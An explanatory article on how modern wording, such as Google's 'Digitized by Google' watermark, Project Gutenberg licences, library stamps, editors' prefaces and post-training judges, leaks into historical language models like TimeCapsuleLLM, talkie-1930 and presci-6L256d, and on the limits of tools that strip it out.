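# Modern wording that digitization and later editions add to historical language models

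## Historical language models and the two ways modern wording reaches them

A historical language model is trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen year, its cutoff. The aim is a model whose writing and judgments roughly match those in the books and newspapers of the period. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call theirs a "vintage" language model in *Introducing talkie*, while Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) use the term "History LMs" in *A Language Model from 1913*. Historians and social scientists want to use these models to study how people reasoned before they knew what came next. The models are also useful to AI researchers, because one with a 1930 cutoff should not have memorised the answers to a modern test.

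Modern wording still appears in the output of historical language models. TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, yet Luo and colleagues note that it produces the modern phrase "Digitized by Google". A harder case would be a hypothetical model with a 1913 cutoff that answers a question about empire by remarking that the older literature contains attitudes readers now find offensive. The remark could come from a publisher's warning in a reprint that was part of the training text. It could also reflect a habit of politeness the model picked up later, when its makers used a modern chatbot to help teach it to hold a conversation. The wording would be the same either way, so readers need to find out which stage of training produced the remark before they can judge its value.

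### From the printed page to a conversation partner

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits the training text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. This procedure does not separate an author's words from anything else in the file. The result is a base model, which continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it.

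Post-training turns the base model into one that replies to requests. *Lecture 2* of the RLHF Book course puts instruction tuning first. In this step, the model learns from instruction data, which are pairs of requests and suitable answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which a judge, frequently another AI model, scores the model's replies, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

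Post-training a historical model is awkward because the archives hold nothing quite like the conversations it has to learn. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that no authentic conversation exists between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so someone has to make one up. The makers of talkie-1930 built their instruction data from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar texts, but they still used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

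Modern wording also enters through the corpus. Before a model can learn from an old book, someone has to scan it and run optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns page images into text. OCR transcribes whatever text is in the image, including a library's ownership stamp. Scanning projects, libraries, transcribers and later editors also add text. Together, these additions make up the digitization apparatus, or apparatus for short. OCR also damages the period text. The Decoder reports that in the talkie team's experiments, training on standard OCR output gave only 30 percent of the performance that training on human transcriptions gave with the same amount of computation, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

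Leakage is the general word for material from after the cutoff that gets into a historical model, whether through the corpus or through post-training. One common way to look for it is to measure how improbable a given text is to the model, in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the sum of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum into bits. Dividing again by the text's length in bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte) makes models with different vocabularies comparable, since one model may split a word into three tokens where another keeps it whole. For example, a 100-byte sentence with an NLL of 83.2 would come to 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. A higher figure means the model predicted the text less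 well.

Luo and colleagues applied the measure to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Their model, TypewriterLM, averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its 1913 cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. The figures for talkie-1930 were 1.138 and 1.605. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed roughly level from decade to decade. These results are decent evidence that the cutoffs are real on the whole, but they are averages over many sentences about events, so a model could show the same rise and still give a very high probability to the next word of a library notice.

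### The models

Training from scratch is expensive, but people do it because cheaper methods leave modern traces. Underwood and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, giving it the date and examples of the prose. They then used a separate model to estimate when each continuation was written, and compared the spread of estimates with the spread for real passages, on a scale where 0 means the two coincide. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, while a small model pretrained only on books of 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006. A modern model further trained on period passages scored 0.002, but when expert readers had to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose the real one 56 percent of the time and the tuned model's 30 percent. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the outputs also contained giveaways such as "in 1914, it is not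 yet known that".

Most of the evidence on added wording comes from eight models or model families. Besides the English ones, they include a Polish family, which Kocur (2026) built and documented in unusual detail in *Wieszcz-XIX*. They also include a very small model, described in wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, whose training text stops at 1543, the year Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* was published. In the table, M stands for millions and B for billions.

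| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 16M to 1.2B | 1875 | London English from 1800 on, from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive | Kocur |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34B | 1899 | British texts published 1837–1899 | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | 1900 | English text from before 1900 | Luo and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 1913 | 54B tokens of English, 97.7% of it books from Harvard Library | Luo and colleagues |
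| Ranke-4B | 4B | several, 1913 to 1946 | 80B tokens of dated historical text | Kocur |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47M, 107M and 349M | 1918 | 3.1B words of Polish, mostly periodicals, from the Internet Archive and the library Wolne Lektury | Kocur |
| talkie-1930 | 13B | end of 1930 | 260B tokens of English: books, newspapers, periodicals, journals, patents, case law | Levine and colleagues |
| presci-6L256d | 17.7M | 1543 | 306 English texts from Project Gutenberg | wal.sh |

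The maker's page *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)* describes a smaller version of GPT-1900 with 1.7B parameters. Hobbyists also train historical models. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, trained a 340M model with a 1900 cutoff for about $80, and concedes that restricting a corpus to a particular year is error-prone. Bromley (2026) announced the most recent model, lariat-1.7b, in *large lariat model* on 9 November 2026. Its only purpose is to detect the writing of the American humorist Will Rogers. Bromley has not released it, so nobody else can yet check it for added wording.

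The cutoff column gives the latest date of each model's training text, which is little indication of the year from which the model seems to write. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700 and has the most text from between 1800 and 1900. When asked for the meaning of "train", the model described cars behind a locomotive, and for "coach" it described a vehicle with two horses. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, from the newsletter Res Obscura, compares language models in general to palimpsests, manuscripts in which older writing shows through the newer.

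The dates in the column also do not all measure the same thing. For TypewriterLM, the date is meant to be the publication date. For presci-6L256d, it is the date of composition, so a work written long before 1543 can enter the corpus in a Victorian translation, with the translator's preface attached. wal.sh acknowledges that the cutoff removes later ideas from the works themselves but not from the files that contain them, so the model may well have learned from a Victorian scholar explaining what a modern physics textbook contains, even though it was never trained on such a textbook.

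### Modern facts and modern wording

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie-1930 named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal legislation. Levine and colleagues attribute this leakage of a modern fact to imperfect filtering of the pretraining corpus. Modern wording is any language from after the cutoff, whether or not it carries information about the later world. It includes text that reports no event, such as "Digitized by Google", a clause about redistributing an electronic text, or a warning that a book reflects the prejudices of its time.

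Most checks on historical models concern facts. Ranke-4B's lead author, Daniel Göttlich, described his team's precautions in a 2025 Hacker News thread, *History LLMs*. The team dropped documents whose source gave an uncertain date, used the latest date when several were possible, and verified during training that the model was learning facts from before the cutoff and none from after it. These steps are sensible, but a modern content warning in the front matter of a correctly catalogued 1890 book could get past all of them.

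TimeCapsuleLLM shows that a model can display one kind without the other. Luo and colleagues gave each model the description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened, and a modern model judged the answers. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of any of the 1,350 events after 1875, even by the lenient standard that ignores the year. But it also got none of the 394 events before 1875 fully right, and only 0.5 percent by the lenient standard. It is too weak to recall events of any date, so its score on later events is almost no evidence of what was in its corpus. Repeating a stock phrase takes much less ability than recalling a fact on request, particularly if the phrase appeared in the same words in file after file while any one later event was mentioned in a handful of places, if at all. That explanation is an inference, though it fits what the model does.

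Differences in ability also complicate the comparison of a base model with its tuned version. By the lenient standard, talkie-1930's recall of events after its cutoff rose from 0.3 percent in the base model to 0.9 percent after post-training, or from about three to about nine of 1,025 events. Over the same step, its recall of events before the cutoff rose from 8.8 to 53.3 percent. The tuned model is far better at answering questions, so it is most likely recalling more of what it had already learned from the corpus, rather than later facts added by post-training.

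Wording can be measured more directly, without relying on a model's recall of events. Kocur placed period words and post-1918 words in matching sentences and compared how many bits per byte each model used to encode them. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model used about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. This test would still miss a modern disclaimer written entirely in words that were already common in 1900, as many disclaimers could be.

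Attitudes are even harder to judge. When Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether passages were plausible for a writer of 1914, the experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They found the work difficult and often had to do research before deciding. They had to judge, for example, how ethnocentric a passage from 1914 should be. Luo and colleagues concede that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM without their tests detecting it.

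### What depends on the source of the wording

How a modern notice reached a model determines how to remove it. If it came in through the corpus, the makers have to find it there, take it out and pretrain again. TypewriterLM's pretraining run covered about 140 billion tokens. If the notice came from post-training, the base model can stay as it is and only the later step needs redoing. One of TypewriterLM's two tuned versions learned from just 1,030 examples on a single processor. A wrong diagnosis can therefore waste a lot of computation, and new instruction data will not remove a library stamp from what the base model has learned. The source of "Digitized by Google" is easy to identify. TimeCapsuleLLM's models only complete text, as Kocur notes, and had no conversational training, so the phrase must come from the pretraining text. The source is seldom so easy to identify in models that have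 been through both stages, such as talkie-1930.

Modern wording can also mislead historians who use these models as evidence. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that prompting cannot remove a modern model's knowledge of later events, much as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget that the Second World War followed. They want models that reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments of a period, so that researchers can study how people might have reasoned at the time. Such a model could at best represent published writing, which leans towards the educated, and they relay a warning that archives survive and are digitized unevenly. Even within those limits, the model is useful for this purpose only if its judgments come from the period. If the replies of a model with a 1913 cutoff express discomfort about empire, a historian might take that as evidence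 of real dissent before the First World War, but the discomfort may come from a librarian's note written in 2015 or from the habits of whichever AI model graded the replies.

Ranke-4B's makers have made this concern a design goal, which they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a page describing the project's code repository, summarizes this as interfering as little as possible with the normative judgments the model acquired in pretraining. The reasoning is that if those judgments are the evidence, later training should leave them alone. Outsiders could not test how well this works as of about May 2026, because the models were still not public. The goal also covers only post-training, one of the two routes by which modern wording reaches a model. Where the corpus contains an editor's later apology for a book, the model absorbs that apology in pretraining, and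 a post-training method that leaves the model's norms undisturbed will preserve it.

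## Notices added by scanning projects, libraries and Project Gutenberg

Most of the apparatus in a digitized book consists of ownership stamps, shelf marks, scanning credits and terms of use. This is the easiest added wording to recognise, because the same few organisations attach nearly the same words to thousands of books. It also accounts for the clearest case so far of apparatus appearing in a historical model's output.

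The second volume of Alexander Balfour's novel *The Foundling of Glenthorn* (1823) is one of the texts in *TimeCapsuleLLM-v1-dataset*. Hayk Grigorian, who started the TimeCapsuleLLM project, published the dataset to train a model with an 1875 cutoff. The file begins with a university library's stamp, which the OCR software read as "LI E) R.AR.Y OF THE U N IVLR5ITY", followed by "82.3", "6l9lf" and "V.2." The "82.3" is almost certainly 823, the Dewey Decimal number for English fiction, and "6l9lf" looks like B191f, with a B for Balfour and an f for *Foundling*. Melvil Dewey published his system in 1876, so the shelf mark was written after the model's cutoff.

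### What libraries and scanning projects add

Libraries mark a book for as long as they own it. In the scanned books behind TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues found ownership stamps, institutional mottoes, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors. Some marks of this kind are old enough to belong in the corpus, such as a donor's bookplate from 1880 when the cutoff is 1913, but readers can't tell from a plain text file whether a label dates from 1880 or 1985. Other marks are plainly modern. In the TimeCapsuleLLM data, an 1829 treatise on printing and dyeing has "TOE GETTY CENITEF^" under its title, which must be the Getty Center, a Los Angeles institution of the late twentieth century.

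Google did much of the scanning. According to its *GBS and Libraries*, Google typically pays for digitization, while the partner library pays for gathering and reshelving the books. Google then adds its own page to the front of the files that readers download. The page begins "This is a digital copy of a book that was preserved for generations". In it, Google explains that the copyright has expired and that old notes in the margins will show up in the scan. Under the heading "Usage guidelines", Google asks readers to use the files non-commercially, send no automated queries, leave the Google watermark in place, and stay within the law. Google calls itself "we" throughout and addresses the person who downloaded the book.

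Three of the ten files in the public preview of Grigorian's dataset open with this notice. In one of them, OCR has turned "that was preserved for generations" into "lhal w;ls preserved for general ions", so a search for the exact sentence would find only the other two. The preview files are the first ten of about 6,940, far too few to estimate how many contain the notice, but they show that it was left in the training text.

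Google also prints a watermark, "Digitized by Google", at the foot of each page image, where OCR software picks it up. The software often misreads the logo, which is why "Digitized by VjOOQIC" is a common line in old books on the Internet Archive. In a 300-page novel, the notice at the front occurs once and the watermark about 300 times. The front notice describes the book as "carefully scanned by Google" and does not contain the phrase "Digitized by Google", so a model that produces that phrase most likely learned it from the watermark.

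Other organisations add their own wording, and a single book can pass through several of them.

| Who adds it | Typical wording | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Holding library | "Harvard College Library", a shelf mark, a donor's name | Binding, flyleaves, title page |
| Google, front notice | "This is a digital copy of a book…", usage guidelines, a web address | One page at the front |
| Google, watermark | "Digitized by Google" | Foot of every page |
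| Internet Archive | "Digitized by the Internet Archive in 2007 with funding from…", a web address | One of the first pages |
| HathiTrust | "Generated on" with a date, a permanent web address, "Public Domain, Google-digitized" | Edge of every page of a downloaded copy |
| JSTOR | "Early Journal Content on JSTOR, Free to Anyone in the World" | Cover page of each article |

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scans books itself and also hosts scans that users have copied from Google. Kocur found sets of three Google uploads of the same scan while removing duplicates from the Polish corpus. HathiTrust is a repository shared by research libraries, and a large part of its holdings came from the Google project. In its guidance on reuse, HathiTrust says that the volumes Google digitized carry extra restrictions, and asks people who republish its page images to credit it as the source.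 A page that went from a library to Google and then to HathiTrust may therefore show an ownership stamp, a watermark and a line giving the download date. JSTOR, the journal archive, similarly uses a cover page to identify an article as one of nearly 500,000 it has made free and to encourage people to share them.

The OCR process also records details such as the program's name, the image resolution and an estimate of the text's accuracy, but most of these stay out of the book's text. The Internet Archive keeps them in a separate record and offers the recognised text as a plain file. It also displays that text on a web page, under a heading that begins "Full text of". Anyone who collects the web page instead of the plain file will get the heading and the site's menus along with the novel.

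### Inside a Project Gutenberg file

Michael Hart started Project Gutenberg in 1971 to give away electronic copies of books. Its volunteers type out or correct the text by hand, so the material they add contains hardly any OCR errors. Large parts of this added material are the same from one file to the next. A current file usually has a header, a start marker, a line crediting the volunteers, the book, an end marker and a long licence.

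The header of Project Gutenberg's *The United States Bill of Rights* (1972) is typical. It offers the ebook to "anyone anywhere in the United States and most other parts of the world" and tells readers in other countries to check their own laws. A few catalogue lines follow, giving a release date of December 1972, an update date of December 2024 and "United States" as the author. The start marker, a line of capitals between asterisks, comes next. In a training corpus that included the whole file, all this would appear as the beginning of an eighteenth-century text.

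Volunteers add credits and notes between the markers. Marie Lebert's *Project Gutenberg (1971-2005)*, a history of the project, has "Produced by Al Haines" right after its start marker. George Borrow's *Marsk Stig's Daughters and other Songs and Ballads* has a longer credit there, with an email address and details of the 1913 pamphlet that David Price transcribed. The credit in Flora Annie Steel's *The Mercy of the Lord* (1914) includes the transcriber's name and the phrase "page scans provided by Google Books", so Google's name can enter a corpus even through a hand-corrected text. Many files also have a transcriber's note, at the front or the back, listing the printer's errors that the volunteers corrected and the spellings they left alone.

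The licence at the end runs to nearly 3,000 words. For a novel that is a small addition, but the Gettysburg Address has only about 270 words, so its licence is roughly ten times as long as the speech. Project Gutenberg opens it with "PLEASE READ THIS BEFORE YOU DISTRIBUTE OR USE THIS WORK", and then sets out five numbered sections:

- Section 1 contains the terms, in clauses numbered from 1.A to 1.F. Anyone who uses the ebook agrees to them. A person who charges for copies under the Project Gutenberg name must pay a royalty of 20 percent of gross profits, and must refund a buyer who rejects the terms in writing within 30 days. The warranty disclaimer comes at the end of the section, partly in capitals, and includes the formula "AS-IS".
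- Section 2 is about the project's mission.
- Section 3 describes the Project Gutenberg Literary Archive Foundation, which runs the project, including its tax status.
- Section 4 is the appeal for donations.
- Section 5 gives general information and credits Hart with the idea.

The Foundation writes as "we" and addresses the reader as "you", but in much of Section 1 "you" means a distributor, since ordinary readers have no buyers to refund. The licence sets out permissions and duties: you may copy the work, you must return or destroy it, you agree to the following. Hardly anything in a Victorian novel sounds like this. Nineteenth-century contracts are closer, since they also have warranties, parties and numbered clauses, so legal language alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on the licence. The trademark, the word "ebook" and the web address are much better evidence.

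Clause 1.E.4 of the Project Gutenberg licence forbids people to detach the licence from the work, but clause 1.C lets them do what they like with a public-domain text if they remove every reference to Project Gutenberg. Project Gutenberg's *Permissions, Licensing and other Common Requests* explains that nobody can grant or withhold permission for a public-domain text, and that the royalties are for commercial use of the project's name. Someone building a corpus can therefore remove all the added wording, but removing only part of it may breach the terms. Google, by contrast, asks people to leave its watermark in place.

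### How the wording has changed

Project Gutenberg files from the 1990s had a legal statement at the front called "The Small Print!", which opened with a question about why it was there and the answer "You know: lawyers." The book came after the statement's own end marker. Project Gutenberg later moved its legal text to the back and made it more formal, although its permissions page still uses the name "Small Print License". Someone who knows only recent files would look for the legal text at the wrong end of the older ones.

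The header and markers kept changing after that. *Index of the Project Gutenberg Works of William Wood* (2019) already has the longer permission that mentions the United States, but its start marker is in an older form.

| File | Date given in the file | Start marker begins | Header offers the ebook to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marsk Stig's Daughters* | 7 October 2008 | `***START OF THE PROJECT` | "anyone anywhere" |
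| *Project Gutenberg (1971-2005)* | 26 October 2008 | `*** START OF THIS PROJECT` | "anyone anywhere" |
| *Index of… William Wood* | 16 June 2019 | `*** START OF THIS PROJECT` | anyone in the United States and most other places |
| *The United States Bill of Rights* | updated 6 December 2024 | `*** START OF THE PROJECT` | anyone in the United States and most other places |

The markers in the two files from 2008 differ in spacing and wording, even though the files appeared 19 days apart, so the form of a marker can't be predicted from the file's date.

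The closing text has varied as well. In Project Gutenberg's *Index of the PG Works of Coningsby Dawson*, a line after the end marker gives the name that the computer file should have, and the trademark sign appears as "-tm". The closing text of Project Gutenberg's index of George Jacob Holyoake's works omits that line, starts with the sentence about updated editions, and uses "™". The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB's *The Full Project Gutenberg License*, which dates from September 2020, has "-tm", while Project Gutenberg's *The World English Bible (WEB)* has "™". The sign is not a reliable way to date a file, because the project's own licence page still has "-tm" and both forms are in use. The wording of that page has also changed slightly, from "not protected by U.S. copyright law" in a copy stored in 2025 to "not restricted" in the newer version.

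These revisions don't reach copies that other people have made. The *Marsk Stig* file in the table is a repost on a document-sharing site and still has its 2008 header. In Manifold's *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, on a publishing platform at the City University of New York, the conversion software treated the licence as a part of the book. The table of contents therefore lists "START: FULL LICENSE" after Melville's story, with the sections on royalties and the Foundation beneath it. Someone who downloaded every chapter from the site would also get the licence, including its text on trademark law, as a second chapter.

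### How stripping tools find the markers

People who want only the book usually run a short program that looks for the markers. The simplest kind deletes everything through the end of the line with the start marker, and everything from the end marker on. This works on many recent files. But a program that searches for the exact wording of the current marker, `*** START OF THE PROJECT`, would work on only the last of the four files in the table. The second and third have "THIS" instead of "THE", and the first is missing a space. Many such programs return the file unchanged when they don't find a marker, so the header stays in without any warning.

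Better tools look for many phrases. `strip_headers`, a popular function in the Python package Gutenberg, reads a file line by line and looks for phrases that tend to come at the end of a header. These include several forms of the start marker, the end of the old Small Print, and credits such as "Produced by" and "E-text prepared by". Whenever a line within about the first 600 begins with one of these phrases, the function discards everything it has kept so far and continues from the next line. This can happen more than once, which is useful because a credit often follows the marker. Further down the file, the function stops at the first line that matches a second list, of end markers.

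The longer list catches more headers, but if a line of the original book begins with "Produced by" within the first few hundred lines, the function will delete the real text before it. This is quite possible in a short preface or a theatre programme from 1890. A builder can avoid this by using a shorter list, but more credits will then remain in the corpus.

A program that cuts a file exactly at the current start marker can still leave an old header in the text. In the Bill of Rights file, the first line after the marker begins a banner, "Welcome To The World of Free Plain Vanilla". The same banner follows the marker in Project Gutenberg's file of *Lincoln's Gettysburg Address*, which first appeared in 1973. The project seems to have put a new header and marker in front of the old ones when it updated these early files in December 2024, treating the old header as part of the book. Tools with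 a list of older phrases might still remove the old header, if the rest of it survives and ends in a form the list covers.

Transcriber's notes are even harder to remove, because they sit inside the markers and volunteers choose their wording. A note at the back may be headed "Transcriber's Note" or "Notes on the text", or have no heading, and it can discuss spelling in the same tone as a Victorian editor. Marker-based tools cannot separate such a note from the book, so somebody has to write a rule for the note itself or read the file.

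*TimeCapsule LLM*, the README of Grigorian's project, advises people who prepare their own texts to remove Project Gutenberg headers and footers, modern annotations and OCR errors, by script or by hand. This is sensible advice, but someone who followed it exactly could still leave in Google's notices, which come from a scanning company rather than Project Gutenberg, are not notes on the book, and contain no errors when OCR reads them correctly.

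### Library catalogue notes

A library's catalogue record for a book lists its author, title, date, subjects and shelf mark, and sometimes includes notes on the binding or previous owner. Since about 2020 many institutions have also published statements about offensive language, such as the US National Archives' statement on "potentially harmful content". Some of these statements warn about the historical documents themselves. Others are about the catalogue descriptions, because earlier cataloguers used terms for peoples and illnesses that their successors now regard as insulting, and libraries have not managed to revise them all. If a historical model's output expressed regret about outdated terms in a catalogue, the model could only have learned this from statements about the descriptions.

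By default, neither kind of statement is in the text of the book, because the scanner photographs pages and the statement is on a website or in a database. According to Kocur's figures, the catalogue records for 93.0 percent of the Polish documents from the Internet Archive include the holding library's own statement that the work is in the public domain. The training text comes from the OCR files, so a statement in the record does not by itself add words to the model.

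Catalogue wording can enter the training text in three ways. A collector may save the library's web page along with the text on it. A library may put a statement on a cover sheet inside the downloadable PDF, as JSTOR does with its terms, and any program that extracts the PDF's text will include it. Finally, the people who train the model may add catalogue wording when they format the documents. The *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the training data for GPT-1900, stores each document's text in one column and its year, title, source and OCR score in others, so a training script that reads only the text column leaves the rest out. Some developers put the title before each document so that the model learns to connect the two. With this corpus, that would add later information. For example, the title given for an issue from 1885 is "Vermont phœnix. [volume] (Brattleboro, Vt.) 1834-1955", in which 1955 is the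 year the newspaper's run ended and "[volume]" is a cataloguer's addition.

There is no documented case yet of a harmful-language statement entering a historical model by any of these routes. Luo and colleagues mention no content statements among the library additions in their scans. So if a model with an early cutoff produces something that sounds like such a statement, a catalogue note is an unlikely source unless the corpus contains web pages or cover sheets.

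### "Digitized by Google" in TimeCapsuleLLM

The two accounts of "Digitized by Google" in TimeCapsuleLLM's output differ on which version produced it. In September 2025, the project's README listed the phrase among the flaws of version 0.5, a 123M-parameter model that Grigorian trained on about 435 MB of text. Luo and colleagues attribute the phrase to a 1.3B-parameter model.

The README is the better source for this because Grigorian trained the model and read its output. SourcePulse's *TimeCapsuleLLM by haykgrigo3*, an automatic summary from when version 0.5 was the newest, also mentions "Digitized by Google" footers. The 1.3B figure does not match any published version. The models in haykgrigorian's *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London* have 1.2B, 700M, 300M and 200M parameters, and Luo and colleagues put the largest at 1.22B when they test it. They print no sample containing the phrase, and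 they cite the project for it instead of a result of their own. They probably applied a remark about the small model to the largest one. But they did test the 1.2B model's recall of events, so they may have seen the phrase there and rounded the size incorrectly.

Grigorian describes the phrase "Digitized by Google" as "OCR noise", which is slightly misleading because it is a correct reading of words that were on the image. The term better fits the stamp in *The Foundling of Glenthorn*, which was garbled. A filter that looks for garbled text would remove "VjOOQIC" but let "Digitized by Google" through.

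It is still unclear whether the 1.2B model has the same flaw. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), the paper on the model, describes a corpus of 136,302 documents from the Internet Archive and four cleaning steps: standardising old characters, removing control characters and scanning debris, collapsing extra spaces, and dropping texts shorter than 100 characters. None of these steps would remove a clean English sentence by Google. Grigorian and Yaghoobian also deliberately kept some of the OCR's unevenness as a trace of the archive's condition. Constantin, who used the project's data for another model, found it full of odd artefacts and broken words, and saw a small test model get steadily worse once training reached those files.

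But when Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave the model the first 50 tokens of documents it had not seen in training, its continuation matched the original exactly less than 1 percent of the time. If a third of those documents had opened with Google's notice, as three of the ten did in the earlier dataset, a model that had memorized the notice should have scored much higher. The notice may be rarer in the larger corpus, or the model may not have memorized it. In either case, the test provides little evidence about the watermark, which sits at the foot of the page and seldom falls within a document's first 50 tokens.

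They also report that no year after 1875 appears anywhere in the corpus. This is surprising for text from the Internet Archive, because its scanning credit normally includes the year of the scan and none of the four steps would have deleted it. Perhaps they counted only years within a certain range, or the credits were already gone before the cleaning they describe. A search for late dates would miss Google's notice and watermark anyway, because they contain no year.

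Readers may not be much help in spotting these leftovers. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two literature scholars a passage by the model about life in a country parish, with stray asterisks that it had probably copied from footnote marks or OCR errors. One of the two took it for a real Victorian text because it was so boring. A watermark containing Google's name is easier to notice than an asterisk, but only if it appears in the passage someone reads. The weights of the 1.2B model are public, so a better check would be to generate a few thousand passages and count how often the watermark phrase and its common misreadings appear.

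## Prefaces, notes and content warnings in later editions

Editors and publishers also add text about the book, such as introductions, footnotes, explanations of hard words and, in recent reissues, warnings about offensive content. These additions are harder to recognise than the standard scanning notice Google puts at the front of thousands of files, because an editor writes a new preface for each book, in ordinary prose and usually on the author's own subject.

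### The date of a work and the date of an edition

A work's date is the year its author wrote or first published it, while an edition's date is the year a publisher issued that version. The two dates are the same for a first edition but can be centuries apart for a reprint. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with an updated preface. A catalogue could correctly give either year, but neither would be right for all the text in the file.

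Booksellers and libraries usually file an edition under the original author. Penguin Random House's January 2023 edition of *To the Lighthouse* is sold as a book by Virginia Woolf with an introduction by Susan Choi. If someone saved the whole ebook under the label "Woolf, 1927", a date filter would accept Choi's introduction as text from 1927.

Selecting texts by the date of the edition would keep out later additions, but this is hardly possible for very early periods, since most medieval works reach the internet through printed editions from the last two hundred years. wal.sh therefore uses the date of composition for presci-6L256d, a small model with a cutoff of 1543. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, does the same for a 983M-parameter model of classical Chinese, accepting any book written before 1840 regardless of when it was first printed. Under this rule, every editor's addition enters the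 training data with the work unless someone removes it.

Introductions are easier to remove than footnotes because they come before the work. Conversion to plain text often moves a footnote from the bottom of the page into the middle of a sentence. Glosses, which explain a difficult word or line, may appear in the margin or between the lines. A translation replaces all of the author's words, so a Victorian translation of a Roman historian describes ancient events in Victorian vocabulary and idiom.

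One of presci-6L256d's published samples begins "And it came to passe in those dayes", which is how the second chapter of Luke opens in the King James Bible of 1611. The gospel is far older than 1543, but that translation is 68 years too late. The model could have learned the phrase from an earlier English Bible, such as William Tyndale's, so it is only a suspicion that later text got into the training data.

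Modernised spelling is a smaller change, and makers of small models have a practical reason to prefer it. presci-6L256d uses a tokenizer fitted to modern web text, which by wal.sh's count needs 3.88 tokens per word for Old English and 1.37 for modernised prose. The model can take in 256 tokens at a time, or about 66 words of Old English and 187 words of modernised prose.

### One page of a medieval arithmetic

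wal.sh illustrates the problem with a page from a 1922 edition of an early English arithmetic. A single page can carry Latin verse from about 1220, a commentary in Middle English, and the editor's sidenote in modern English, and only one of these is the text a collector wanted.

The description fits Steele's *The Earliest Arithmetics in English*, which Robert Steele edited for the Early English Text Society in 1922 and Project Gutenberg released as an ebook in 2008. Its first treatise, *The Crafte of Nombrynge*, quotes a Latin poem by Alexander de Villa Dei a few lines at a time and explains them in English. The passage that defines a digit has four layers:

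| Layer | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's verse | "Sunt digiti numeri qui citra denarium sunt" (the numbers below ten are digits) | About 1220 |
| English commentary | "Here he telles qwat is a digit", then the numbers from nine down to one | Fifteenth century, in Steele's view |
| Steele's sidenote | "What are digits." | 1922 |
| Transcribers' markup | The label "Sidenote", and braces around some letters | 2008 |

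In the plain text these layers run together, and only the bracketed label identifies Steele's. If a cleaning program removed the label but kept the words after it, nothing would show that "What are digits", between the Latin and the Middle English, is modern.

Some of Steele's sidenotes comment on the author, such as "Our author makes a slip here (3 for 1)" next to a worked subtraction. Steele also expanded the scribe's many abbreviations, putting the added letters in italics. The transcribers turned the italics into braces, so the Latin for "numbers" appears as "num{er}i". For the full poem in an appendix, Steele added stanzas from various manuscripts and chose the readings that made the verses scan. Parts of the medieval text are therefore a twentieth-century reconstruction.

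Even a careful builder would have trouble dating this book. wal.sh dates the English arithmetic to about 1300, but Steele judges the language to be fifteenth-century. The Texas A&M library's record of Steele's edition lists the publication date as 1975, when Kraus reprinted it, and 1922 appears only in a note. Project Gutenberg's record lists Steele as editor and the medieval writers as contributors. The volume also reprints a treatise from the 1543 edition of Robert Record's arithmetic, and 1543 is presci-6L256d's cutoff year. wal.sh's selection rule rejects anything dated 1543 or later, as well as works that include material from both sides of that date unless a note explains their dating. The volume as a whole would probably need such a note to be accepted.

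### The flagged quarter of presci-6L256d's texts

wal.sh checked a batch of the model's raw texts for vocabulary from after 1543, and roughly a quarter of them contained some. Almost all of it came from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and other editorial matter. Cleaning removed most of this material, and some survived.

The figure is useful because few people have quantified this problem, but it is rough. wal.sh does not give the size of the batch or how it was chosen, so "a quarter" could mean 5 texts out of 20 or 50 out of 200. The figure is also a share of texts, not words. A book with one late word in a two-page preface counts the same as a book with modern notes on every page, so the figure does not show how much of the training text is late.

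The result also depends on the list of words, which wal.sh does not give. The texts come from Project Gutenberg, so a list that included "ebook" would have flagged nearly every raw file because of its header. Either wal.sh had already removed the headers, or the list left out such words and focused on later ideas. A list of later ideas would miss an 1880 preface that discussed only the life of a saint. It could also flag a medieval text by mistake, since a word like "cell" can mean a monk's room as well as the biological unit.

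Translations are a bigger gap in the check, which would flag one only if the translator happened to use a word on the list. Translations are probably very common among the pre-1543 works now available in English, and many of the translators wrote long after 1543. If translations are dated by when they were made, the late share of the corpus could be far higher than a quarter.

### Modern editing of classical Chinese

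Added text is even harder to distinguish from the original in classical Chinese. Educated people wrote in much the same literary language for some two thousand years, and Liu points out that a preface from 1890 looks no different from one from 1790. Many files in the open collections are twentieth-century critical editions, where the editor's notes are in that same style and mixed into the old text.

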